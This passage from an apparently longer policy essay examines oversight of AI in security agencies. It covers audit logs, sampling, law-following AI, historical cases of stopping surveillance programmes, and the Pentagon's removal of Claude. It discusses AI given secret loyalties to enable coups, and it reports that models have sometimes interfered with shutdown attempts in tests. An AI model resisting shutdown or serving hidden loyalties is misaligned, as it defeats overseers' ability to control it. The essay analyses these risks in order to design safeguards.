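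An agency that controls its own logs can edit them. To guard against this, it can send the watchdog a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that anyone with the log can recompute and that changes if any entry changes. The watchdog could then prove later that someone had altered the log, without having to store the secrets in it. Fingerprints do not help with actions that the software never logged, so the watchdog also has to test whether the logging works.

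Auditors can seldom tell from logs why a model gave someone a high score. Hughes and colleagues describe techniques that estimate which data most affected a score. For language models, they want accurate citations so that an analyst can read the intercepted message itself. An auditor can then judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as a court would with a human analyst's work, although a citation does not reveal the model's inner workings.

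Hughes and colleagues warn that checking citations by hand could use up the time the AI saved, which gives agencies a reason to skip it. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior British officials considered fictional AI findings about election security. Officials in the study were more willing to trust such findings when ordinary intelligence supported them. A legislature could require such support by barring agencies from searching or detaining anyone on an AI flag alone, and an auditor could test compliance by checking the file for a second source.

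### What overseers can do with the records

Neither the British technology panel nor Canada's review agency could check an agency's decisions one by one, and they don't need to. The panel has 120 days a year, or 840 hours at seven hours a day. Spending five minutes on each flag from a single run of the screening tool would take all of that time, and the panel advises on far more than AI. Canada's review agency is about to lose staff.

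By reviewing a random sample of a few hundred flags, the panel could estimate fairly accurately what share of the people flagged were innocent and how carefully analysts had read their files. If each file took an hour, reviewing 400 would take about half of the panel's working time for the year.

Auditors cannot test the claim that the tool catches 99 per cent of threats by sampling files. The 989,902 people it did not flag include one threat, and an auditor could read thousands of their files without finding that person. The only practical test is to run the tool on known past plotters, and most countries have few of them. If a tool caught all 20 in a test, its true rate could still plausibly be as low as 86 per cent, and lower still if new plotters behave differently from past ones. An agency that quotes a precise catch rate to a committee should have to say how many cases the rate is based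 on.

These jobs require a statistician and a software engineer with security clearance and a computer that can run the agency's model. A watchdog with five such people could probably learn more than one with fifty lawyers, though it would still need lawyers to interpret the findings. Malik and colleagues propose questioning officials in closed session, which would fill gaps in the logs but works less well when the system took thousands of steps that no official watched.

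Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal programme to accredit the way each British organisation tests its AI. Inspectors would then not have to start from scratch at every agency. But the technical experts would come from the intelligence services and the rest of government. Unless a watchdog could repeat some of the tests, outsiders would have to rely on the government's opinion of its own testing.

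Limited evidence suggests that outside oversight makes officers trust AI more, although agencies may object that intrusive audits will put their staff off useful tools. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two American war colleges in October 2023 about AI for high-level decisions. They trusted it more when humans kept some control and when outside regulators, particularly international ones, oversaw it. The survey asked about imagined systems, so officers might feel differently once an inspector had asked them to justify something they did with a real one.

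### Staff who refuse or leak

Another check on secret agencies has always been that their work requires many people, any of whom may object. In early 2003, Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, read an NSA request for help in spying on United Nations delegations before a vote on the invasion of Iraq. She gave it to a friend, and through intermediaries it reached *The Observer*, which published it. Prosecutors charged her that November and dropped the case in February 2004. Translation is now one of the tasks that agencies most readily give to software, which leaves fewer people who could object to such a request.

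The need for human staff also limits how much an agency can do. Shereshevsky argues that armed forces have often refrained from attacking lawful targets partly because they could not attack them all. He contrasts a human team that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. His point is theoretical, as he says, but it also applies to surveillance. An agency with 24 reviewers has to decide whom it most needs to watch. If software also did the reviewing, the agency could watch all 10,098 people, and nobody would have read enough of the files to be shocked by them.

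People who seize power have needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running, and some attempts have failed because too many refused. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently capable AI could do this work instead. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems built to obey one leader, systems given secret loyalties during training, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful models. A security agency would be a natural place for any of these, since it already works in secret and can watch a government's opponents.

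Recommended safeguards include rules against AI helping with a coup, independent inspection of models for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to advanced systems among several institutions so that no single office controls them all. For a security agency, sharing access could mean that its watchdog and the intelligence committee's staff get models as capable as the agency's own.

The main objection is that nobody has yet seen the danger this report describes, which depends on AI replacing most of the people a state relies on. The uses agencies have disclosed fall well short of that. But the rules would be much easier to pass before a leader had AI that could do this than afterwards, and models are improving quickly enough that waiting for proof would be unwise.

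Another objection is that human conscience has been a poor safeguard. The NSA collected Americans' telephone records for years before anyone told the public, although many employees must have known. Agencies can move and replace staff who refuse to take part. Leakers are unelected, and they may be wrong about the law or expose an operation that most voters would support. Leaking is therefore a bad substitute for oversight, but it still has some value because officials who fear a leak may drop a plan that they could not defend in public. Automation weakens that fear, since fewer people know each secret and investigators can more easily work out who revealed it.

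### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If software takes over the work of people who might have refused unlawful orders, engineers could try to build that refusal into the software. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article. They want AI agents to obey important laws even when the person in charge tells them not to, unlike "AI henchmen" that are loyal only to their user. Under their proposal, the law would place duties on the agents without treating them as people with rights. They consider law-following agents especially important in government, where officials have the most dangerous powers and a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders.

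An agent of this kind should be able to refuse an order to break into an opposition party's email. It would be much less able to catch an order that is unlawful only because of facts it cannot see. If an analyst types that a judge has approved an interception, the model cannot check this unless it has access to the court's register of warrants. Government lawyers could also supply a secret interpretation of the law that permits the operation. And the screening tool may be lawful, in which case a law-following model would run it every night.

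A model trained to refuse unlawful orders may also refuse lawful ones. If it misjudged one in a thousand, an agency that gave its AI agents 100,000 lawful tasks a day would face 100 wrongful refusals daily, some perhaps during an attack. The D.C. Circuit's majority treated Claude's refusals as evidence of a supply-chain risk, so a company that trained its model this way might lose the Pentagon as a customer. Such training is also open to a democratic objection, because the company would decide in advance what the law means, with no more authority to do so than it had to write usage restrictions.

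Most of these problems shrink if the legislature writes the list of forbidden acts and keeps it short. The model would refuse only clear violations, such as spying on members of parliament without a warrant, and send doubtful cases to a named lawyer who could approve them in writing. The inspector-general would receive a copy of each refusal and approval. This is safer than letting the model contact outsiders whenever it detects a possible crime, because a mistake could expose a secret operation. A committee could also question the lawyer.

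An agency that controls its copy of a model may be able to retrain it until it stops refusing unlawful orders. To check that the model still refuses, inspectors would have to give plainly unlawful orders, in a sealed test, to the copy that staff actually use, and repeat the test after every update.

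## What happened when legislatures, courts and watchdogs ordered a stop

An inspector who finds that an AI system breaks the law achieves little if the agency keeps using it. The best evidence of how agencies would respond to an outside order to stop is how they have responded before. This section examines five cases from the United States, Germany and the Netherlands in which a legislature, court or watchdog tried to end a way of collecting or analysing data. It leaves out the order removing Claude from Pentagon systems because that order came from the executive itself.

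Few of these cases involve modern AI. Total Information Awareness was a research project on data mining, and the American telephone-records programme mapped who had called whom. The disputes over Section 702 and the Dutch data sets were mostly about collecting and keeping information. Only the German judgment expressly covers software that learns. The cases are still good evidence of whether officials obey and whether they look for another legal route, because officials' responses depend more on institutions than on software. They are weaker evidence of how hard it would be to give up a system that staff use all day.

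### Congress cuts off the money

Total Information Awareness (TIA) began in 2002 at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its managers wanted software that could find signs of a coming terrorist attack in credit card, medical, travel and police records. By the end of that year they had agreed to fund 26 research projects, according to IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA*. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to President Reagan, headed the programme. His part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s gave the public further reason to worry about it.

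Congress knew more about TIA than about most intelligence work. Campaigners obtained project documents under freedom of information law, and reporters mocked a plan to identify people by the way they walk. Senator Ron Wyden, who led the opposition, told Government Executive that the discovery of a planned website for betting on terrorist strikes gave him another reason to keep fighting the project (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003). Congress cut off the money in September 2003.

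The ban was broad. Section 8131 of the defence spending Act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred the government from spending money from "this or any other Act" on the programme, on "any successor program" in any federal department, or on the individual components that DARPA had developed. Negotiators from the two chambers also directed the Pentagon to close Poindexter's office immediately.

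However, the same section exempted a programme of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, and left the description to a classified annex that the public could not read. The agencies could deploy these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told IEEE Spectrum that closing the office would not end the government's data mining but would drive it "underground".

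President George W. Bush weakened the annex further when he signed the Act on 30 September. Bush (2003) argued in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* that Congress had not enacted the annex as law, so the executive would treat references to it as "advisory in effect". His constitutional point was reasonable, and he objected to secret law in general, but the annex he treated as advisory was the only text that described the exempted programme.

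The journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) that two of the most important parts of TIA had since moved to a research unit at NSA headquarters, under new names but often under the same contracts. The core prototype was renamed "Basketball", and a later Pentagon document described it in the exact words of the original TIA contract. Genoa II, a set of tools for anticipating attacks, was renamed "Topsail". An employee of the main contractor reminded colleagues that "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion."

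The work lost some of its safeguards for the public when it moved. According to Defense Tech's *"TIA," NSA* (2006), which summarised a later article by Harris, the new managers kept the experimental network running but dropped a multimillion-dollar privacy technology effort. They also abandoned work on audit trails that would have permanently recorded any abuse by users.

It is not clear that anyone disobeyed Congress. The exception authorised some of this work, and nobody can tell without reading the annex whether each project fell within it. Harris relied on documents and unnamed sources, and he found no proof that the NSA used the tools to eavesdrop inside the United States. But legislators were not kept informed after they ordered the stop. In February 2006 Wyden, by then on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had to ask whether Poindexter's projects were "going on somewhere else". The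 director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI did not know. General Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, offered to answer in closed session.

A legislature that defunds an AI system today would face a worse version of this problem, because an agency can copy and rename software more easily than it can move a research programme. If legislators want to exempt some classified work, they can at least state the exemption's limits in the public text and require the executive to tell the intelligence committee about every component it transfers. TIA's tools might still have survived under those terms, but Wyden would not have had to ask about them two years later.

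### The end of bulk telephone records

Congress took much longer to stop the NSA's telephone-records programme, but the stop held better. Every day, American telephone companies sent the agency records of their customers' calls, including the numbers, times and durations but not the conversations. An analyst who suspected that a number was linked to terrorism could look up every number in contact with it, then those numbers' contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts, with no overlap, these three "hops" would reach a million numbers.

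The intelligence committees knew about the programme, but the public did not. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." In June *The Guardian* published a secret court order that Edward Snowden had leaked, and all of Congress could then debate the programme openly. In July the House rejected a proposal to defund it, by 217 votes to 205.

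In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan review body, reported that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. It had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. President Barack Obama limited searches to two hops, which in the example above would cut the reach from a million numbers to 10,000, and required a judge to approve each starting number except in an emergency. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised collection on this scale, although judges on the secret surveillance court had approved it repeatedly since 2006. The appeals court did not halt the programme, because Congress was already debating what to do.

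The legal power for bulk collection expired under a sunset clause on 1 June 2015, which forced Congress to act. The next day it passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection but gave the NSA 180 days to change over. The agency obeyed and ended the old programme at the end of November, almost thirty months after the first leak, but the changeover period gave it time to collect a great deal more data.

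Under the new system the companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain records within two hops of a number that a judge had approved. In 2017 the agency still collected more than 534 million records, including duplicates, from orders aimed at 40 targets. In 2018 it announced that it was deleting all the records it had obtained this way since 2015, because companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive. It suspended the programme early in 2019, and its legal power to collect the records lapsed in March 2020.

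The administration had asked Congress to renew the power permanently even after the NSA stopped using it. The oversight board later found that the replacement had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. The programme's poor results probably did as much as the law to keep it from coming back. Legislators should not expect an agency to give up a useful AI system so readily.

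An agency that ends a surveillance programme may still be able to collect similar data in other ways. In 2011 the NSA ended a court-authorised programme that collected Americans' email records in bulk. In 2015 *The New York Times* reported, citing a document from the NSA's inspector general, that other legal powers, including rules for collecting data abroad, could meet much of the same need.

### Section 702 expires and the collection continues

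Congress let Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expire in 2026, which makes it the best current test of a sunset clause. Section 702 allows agencies to make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The surveillance court approves the general rules once a year. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, which the FBI may search without a warrant.

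Congress gave Section 702 an automatic repeal date when it enacted the power in 2008 and has set a new date at each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Supporters of sunset clauses can point to the 2024 renewal, which contained more than 50 reforms by the count of the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*. They can also point to the FBI's reported searches for Americans' information, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the fall began before the 2024 law.

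A deadline can also help people who want to expand a power. Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress for the Brennan Center, an American legal policy institute, said that the 2024 Act let the government demand help from a much larger range of companies. She also warned that the real number of FBI searches might be much higher, because the bureau had failed to track them all.

No majority in Congress decided in 2026 to end the surveillance. Legislators had already moved the deadline for renewing it to 12 June. On 5 June, seven Republicans joined Democrats in blocking an attempt to bring a longer renewal to a vote in the Senate (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Some of those Republicans wanted changes to the law (Roll Call, *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote*, 2026). The House then failed to pass a short extension before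 its recess.

Other opponents had different reasons. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse in Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill he could not pass. These groups did not have to agree on their reasons because, under a sunset clause, the government needed a majority to keep the power, and it did not have one.

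Even so, the collection did not stop. The repeal left existing court orders in force until they expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court had reportedly approved a new one-year authorisation in March, so the agencies may continue until 17 March 2027, just over nine months after the power lapsed. Companies must still obey the orders they have received, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. In 2008 the same court enforced an order issued under an earlier surveillance law, even though that law had expired.

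Once the authorisation runs out, the agencies will generally have to persuade the court that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent. To keep all the 2025 targets, they would need to file about 960 applications a day. They would presumably drop most targets or look for another legal basis. On 6 June two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to identify other ways to collect the intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order to fill the gap. An order could not easily replace a statute that compels American companies to help, but the president could use one to tell the agencies to collect more abroad.

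Congress may restore the power before the collection stops. Senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups objected that adding it at that stage without adequate debate would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure".

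The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That is a strong argument for renewal, though the figure does not show how much of that intelligence the agencies could get in other ways. Most legislators also lack the court's March order, which they would need to judge the present rules. Cotton and Senator Mark Warner asked the administration to publish it within 15 days, but the administration had not done so by late June.

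A law that sets an expiry date for an AI system would need a stricter rule for winding it down. If a legislature let the legal authority for the hypothetical ranking tool lapse, a similar transition clause could allow the agency to keep scoring residents for most of another year. The law could instead allow existing investigations to finish but ban new scores from the day the authority expires. It would also need a rule for what happens to the old scores.

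### Germany's court strikes down the rules

The German case comes closest to modern AI. Police in the state of Hesse used hessenDATA, a version of software from the American company Palantir, thousands of times a year to link databases and search for connections between people. Hamburg had passed a law nearly identical to Hesse's but had not yet used it. Although these are police forces, they were doing the same kind of work as the ranking tool, looking for future offenders in records the state already holds.

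In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints from 2019 and 2020 about police data analysis laws in Hesse and Hamburg. According to the court's summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), both states had let police analyse unlimited amounts of data, by almost any method, without first identifying a sufficiently concrete danger. The judges held that automated analysis intrudes on the privacy of everyone whose records go into it, and that this intrusion is separate from the original collection of the records.

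This directly answers the argument that a warrant for collecting data is enough. The judges also refused to limit their ruling to what hessenDATA could do at the time. The laws would have permitted self-learning systems and predictions of how dangerous individuals were, so the states had to justify those uses even if the technology was not yet available. A legislature can apply the same approach to AI agents and judge a power by what it would allow rather than by the software an agency has today.

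The court set out a sliding scale. If a law lets police combine many kinds of data with powerful methods, they need an identifiable danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. If the law restricts both the data and the methods, a lower threshold may be enough. In the mildest case, where the software only finds what officers could realistically have found more slowly by hand, the ordinary limits on reusing data may be enough. The invented ranking tool would almost certainly fail this test, because it scores two million people every night without any particular danger to justify it.

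The court treated the two laws differently depending on whether police already relied on them. It declared Hamburg's provision void at once but left Hesse's in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because the judges thought police work there might depend on it. Until then, officers could use the provision only if specific facts made them suspect that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow. They had to explain this in writing in each case and could not include data from sources such as telephone surveillance or undercover investigators.

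The court considered only the software's use to prevent crimes, and dismissed as inadmissible the complaints about a second power, which allowed analysis to avert dangers. Even for the part they struck down, the judges asked for repairs to the law rather than a permanent ban, as Bäuerle (2026) points out in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*. Both states rewrote their laws, and the federal government and other states began legislating too. By September 2026, two of the new laws already faced constitutional complaints.

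The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, has challenged Hesse's revised law and set out its complaint against Bavaria's (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, 2025). The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, argues that Hesse's new text still does not specify which data and methods the police may use. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the limits the court described, especially the power to choose which databases to include.

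The federal government wants to extend automated analysis. Its drafts would allow the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police to use it, according to Rohrbach (2026) in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*. A separate draft would add such powers to the code of criminal procedure. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects that this draft sets the thresholds too low and does not require a judge's approval.

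The court allowed legislatures to try again, and they did so in public, where opponents could read the new rules and sue, so it would be unfair to call all this disobedience. But the judgment has so far led to wider use of automated analysis, and each new challenge may take years. An expert statement to Berlin's state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, criticised legislators for increasingly leaving security law to the court and then copying its minimum limits into statute.

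Hesse may eventually lose the product for other reasons. ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) reports that the state's Palantir licence is due to end in 2027. The law would still let the police use a similar product.

Germany's intelligence services are even further from stopping their automated analysis, which, according to Interface, they have expanded for more than ten years without specific rules from the legislature. The 2023 judgment does not apply to them directly, but Interface thinks it offers guidance for reform. Public debate has been almost entirely about the police, whose use of Palantir is widely known.

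### Dutch watchdogs that can say no

Most watchdogs can only make recommendations, but two Dutch bodies can give binding orders. One is the TIB, a three-member commission that reviews requests to use certain intrusive powers under the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017. It does so after a minister approves a request and normally before an agency acts on it. At least two members must have long experience as judges, and the third can be a technical expert. If the TIB finds a request unlawful, the minister's approval lapses.

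The TIB has refused requests every year, though only a small share of them. An agency can narrow a refused request and apply again. The system is still stronger than a recommendation, because the agency has to improve its case before it can act. It also covers software directly, since the 2017 Act requires approval, with a TIB review, before the agencies use automated analysis of bulk intercepted metadata to identify people.

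The second body, the CTIVD, inspects the agencies and has a separate section that rules on complaints. A dispute over hacked data shows the difference between its advice and its orders. The agencies had obtained very large data sets by hacking, mostly about people of no intelligence interest. The law gave them at most 18 months to assess which data was relevant and destroy the rest, but they declared entire sets relevant and kept them. In September 2020 the CTIVD reported that this was unlawful and recommended destroying the data. Ministers refused because they considered the sets too valuable to lose.

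The digital rights group Bits of Freedom then complained. In June 2022 the CTIVD's complaints section ordered the agencies to destroy five data sets, and ministers accepted that the decision bound them. The facts had changed little in 21 months, but the watchdog was now using a power to give orders. Of the five cases, this one provides the best evidence that even a respected watchdog can't rely on persuasion.

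The order also depended on the CTIVD having already published its findings, which allowed Bits of Freedom to complain. Few overseers of secret agencies publish their findings in such detail. The order covered data but not software, so an equivalent order for AI would also have to name any models trained on the data.

The government responded with a temporary Act, which took effect in July 2024 for four years. The Act made it easier for the agencies to keep bulk data sets for longer. In investigations of countries with offensive hacking programmes, it also replaced some of the TIB's advance checks with monitoring by the CTIVD during operations. The CTIVD can order the agencies to halt an operation and destroy the data, and ministers can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

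Supporters wanted this change because hostile hackers move between servers quickly, and an agency that needs new approval for each one may lose them. But Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan. Advance approval protects people before any intrusion, while a halt can only limit the damage. A watchdog would need both powers over an AI agent that can act in minutes, and the power to halt would work only if inspectors could follow the operation live. The 2022 order remains the more useful public test because most uses of the CTIVD's halting power would concern secret operations.

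### The cases compared

The table compares the stops by how much the people who ordered them knew, how long they took and what survived.

| Case | Who ordered the stop? | What did they know? | How long did it take? | Did the agency obey? | Did the capability return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Information Awareness | Congress, by cutting funds | Much about the research, but most could not read the exception | Under two years from the programme's start | Yes, for the public programme | Yes, in part, secretly and under new names |
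| Telephone records | Congress, by statute | A great deal, after a leak | Almost 30 months from disclosure | Yes, after a six-month transition | In a narrower form, until 2019 |
| Section 702 | Congress, by failing to renew it | The law and annual statistics, but not the latest court order | The power has lapsed, but collection may run nine months longer | The final deadline is in March 2027 | Congress may restore it first |
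| Hesse and Hamburg | Federal Constitutional Court | The laws and the police's account of their practice | More than three years from the first complaint | Yes, both states changed their laws | Yes, under new public laws and in more states |
| Dutch data sets | CTIVD complaints section | The agencies' own files | 21 months from its first public finding | Ministers accepted the order | A later law allows longer storage |

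No agency openly defied an order in any of these cases. That is encouraging, but defiance was never the most likely problem, because officials had easier options, such as using an exception, waiting out a transition period or asking the legislature for a new law. The text of a stop order for an AI system should therefore address those options.

Two of the stops, the ban on bulk collection of telephone records and the Dutch order to destroy data, clearly ended something an agency was doing. In both cases, the people giving the order knew the activity in detail and had the power to bind the agency. Both orders also specified what had to end, precisely enough for someone to check. Congress banned bulk collection of telephone records by any agency using the listed legal powers, so the NSA could not comply by renaming its programme. In the Dutch case, the CTIVD identified five specific data sets.

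A binding decision can make an agency give up a tool it values, at least when the watchdog already has the files and what must be destroyed is easy to identify. The telephone programme had produced little, which made it easier to give up, but Dutch ministers accepted the order even though they had insisted that their data sets were important.

A capability's return does not always mean that a stop has failed, because a legislature is entitled to change its mind about a system it has banned. An agency should not be able to make that decision for it. German legislatures passed their new laws in public, so voters could find out who had supported them, and courts could review the result. TIA's tools, by contrast, moved to a unit at the NSA under new names, and even the senator who had led the campaign against them could not find out what had happened.

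The telephone programme was also easier to stop than an AI system may be, because the NSA depended on companies to send it new records every day. Once the law changed, lawyers and engineers outside the agency had to stop sending them. An agency that runs its own copy of a model on data it already holds needs no outside help, and nobody outside would notice if it carried on after being ordered to stop.

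## Whether a system in use can be shut down in practice

Some AI systems rely more on outsiders than a model that an agency runs itself. Who can carry out a shutdown order depends on whose computers hold the model.

### Who controls the copy

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model, and everyone else has to send requests to someone who is running it.

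With a hosted service, the supplier keeps the weights and the agency's staff use the model over a network. Either side can end access in minutes, because the supplier can cancel the agency's accounts and the agency can block the connection. American civilian agencies acted quickly after President Trump told them on Friday 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, the government's purchasing agency announced that day that it was suspending Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the personnel office blocked access to Claude. Treasury staff had lost access by the end of the following week. Access can return just as quickly, and the agency keeps every summary and score the model has already produced.

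When a model runs on a classified network, the supplier has handed over a copy. The supplier can refuse to deliver a newer version, but the old one will keep working. The agency's staff, or the contractors who run the network for them, can stop the model running in minutes, but they will still have the weights, the backups, any versions they have adapted, and the software they built to use the model.

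Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The developer can later take the file off its website or change the licence, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. An agency that uses such a model does not depend on a supplier, so a stop order has to go to the agency itself. The same is largely true of a model the agency built, except that outsiders may not know it exists.

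| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On the supplier's computers | The supplier, or the agency by cutting the connection | The agency's earlier results, and a service that either side can help restore |
| On a classified network | The agency or its contractors | The weights, backups, adapted versions and connected software |
| On any computer, from published weights | Whoever runs that copy | Every other copy |

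An AI agent may also run outside the agency's own computers, for example in a foreign port's network where the agency has planted it. If the agent takes instructions from a server that the agency runs, staff can tell it to stop while the connection lasts. If its designers made it work alone to avoid detection, staff may have no way to reach it. In tests, models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. Designers should therefore put an expiry date in ordinary software outside the model, so that stopping the agent does not depend on the model.

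### No switch at the supplier's end

The best public evidence about classified copies comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, warned in a March memorandum that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In a court declaration on 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation.

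Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, denied this under oath. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'," he wrote, as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), a repost of a WIRED report. He explained that Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The deployed model does not change with use. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, and instead has to train a new model and have the Pentagon approve it.

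The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect a harmful request and sometimes intervene. The version for national security work only gives each request a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring cannot block anything.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this. But the Pentagon ran the systems, was auditing them for intrusions, and would have gained a great deal by finding a back door, yet it offered no evidence of one. Michael's second declaration, a week later, left out the claim about switching Claude off, and the government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Judge Rita Lin treated Anthropic's account as undisputed.

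Anthropic made the same argument in Washington in April, in a 96-page filing that Newsday described as partly an answer to the judges' questions. In September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, holding that the defence secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology.

Anthropic's account is strong evidence, but only about one supplier's model in early 2026. Other suppliers may have kept more access. Anthropic's engineers reportedly work inside the NSA on Mythos, and an engineer there could stop a model, but only with permissions that the agency had granted and could withdraw.

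Anthropic cannot remotely turn off a classified copy of Claude. That is reassuring for a military commander, but it means Congress could not shut the system down through the company. Congress would have to order the Pentagon to turn it off, then rely on the Pentagon's staff to obey and report truthfully.

Engineers could build in a way for an outsider to shut a model down. For example, the software might refuse to load the model each month until the inspector-general issued a new digital key, so the model would stop if the inspector-general did nothing. An agency that controls the machines could remove this check, but an inspector who examined them might notice. A more serious problem is that an enemy could disable the model during an operation by blocking the key. The Pentagon excluded a supplier partly because it feared unexpected shutdowns, so it would probably resist giving an outsider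 the power to shut down its models.

### Taking Claude out of the Pentagon

On 5 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, or until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. Officials also had to write the ban into current and future contracts.

The conditions for a stop order could hardly have been easier. The people who wanted Claude removed ran the Pentagon, and rival suppliers were eager to provide a replacement. Anthropic had promised to help with "a smooth transition to another provider" and to keep its models available for as long as the Pentagon needed them.

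Even so, the government could not stop using Claude immediately. When Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was blacklisting Anthropic, he also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was demanding Claude for itself while forbidding its contractors to use it.

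In early March, with the United States at war with Iran, Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, relayed a CBS News report that the military was using Claude in the war. The phase-out period allowed this, so the headline is a little unfair. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

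Scientific American reported that the work was slow because staff had to remove each connection between Claude and other software separately, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. One expert called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office took many months.

The staff also had to adapt. Each model makes different mistakes, and people who have used one for months learn where to check its work. An analyst who knows that a model often confuses similar names will double-check names. A new model may get the names right but misread dates, and until the analyst discovers this, checking the names will make its output seem more reliable than it is. Retraining therefore takes more than a course on how to operate the new model, and mistakes are most likely in the first weeks.

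Contractors' trade associations reported similar trouble to Judge Lin. They described cancelled contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray", and said that some members had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The associations supported Anthropic in the case, but any company with a model built into its product could plausibly face the same problem.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work on Maven, a Palantir system that helps the military sort and analyse intelligence, had moved "months ago". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

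The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report relaying the BBC's, the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was in several systems. The removal took about seven months and finished roughly a month late. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

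Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael had quarrelled with Anthropic, and Sankar's company sells a system whose buyers want to be able to swap models. Sankar may still be right. If operations did not suffer, a likely reason is that the military kept using Claude until a replacement was ready. An order to stop immediately would have been a much harder test of the claim.

The removal may also have been less complete than the memorandum required. Judge Lin noted news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around April, weeks after the order to remove every Anthropic product. The NSA would be a good place to start for anyone verifying the removal in December 2026.

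### What dependence costs

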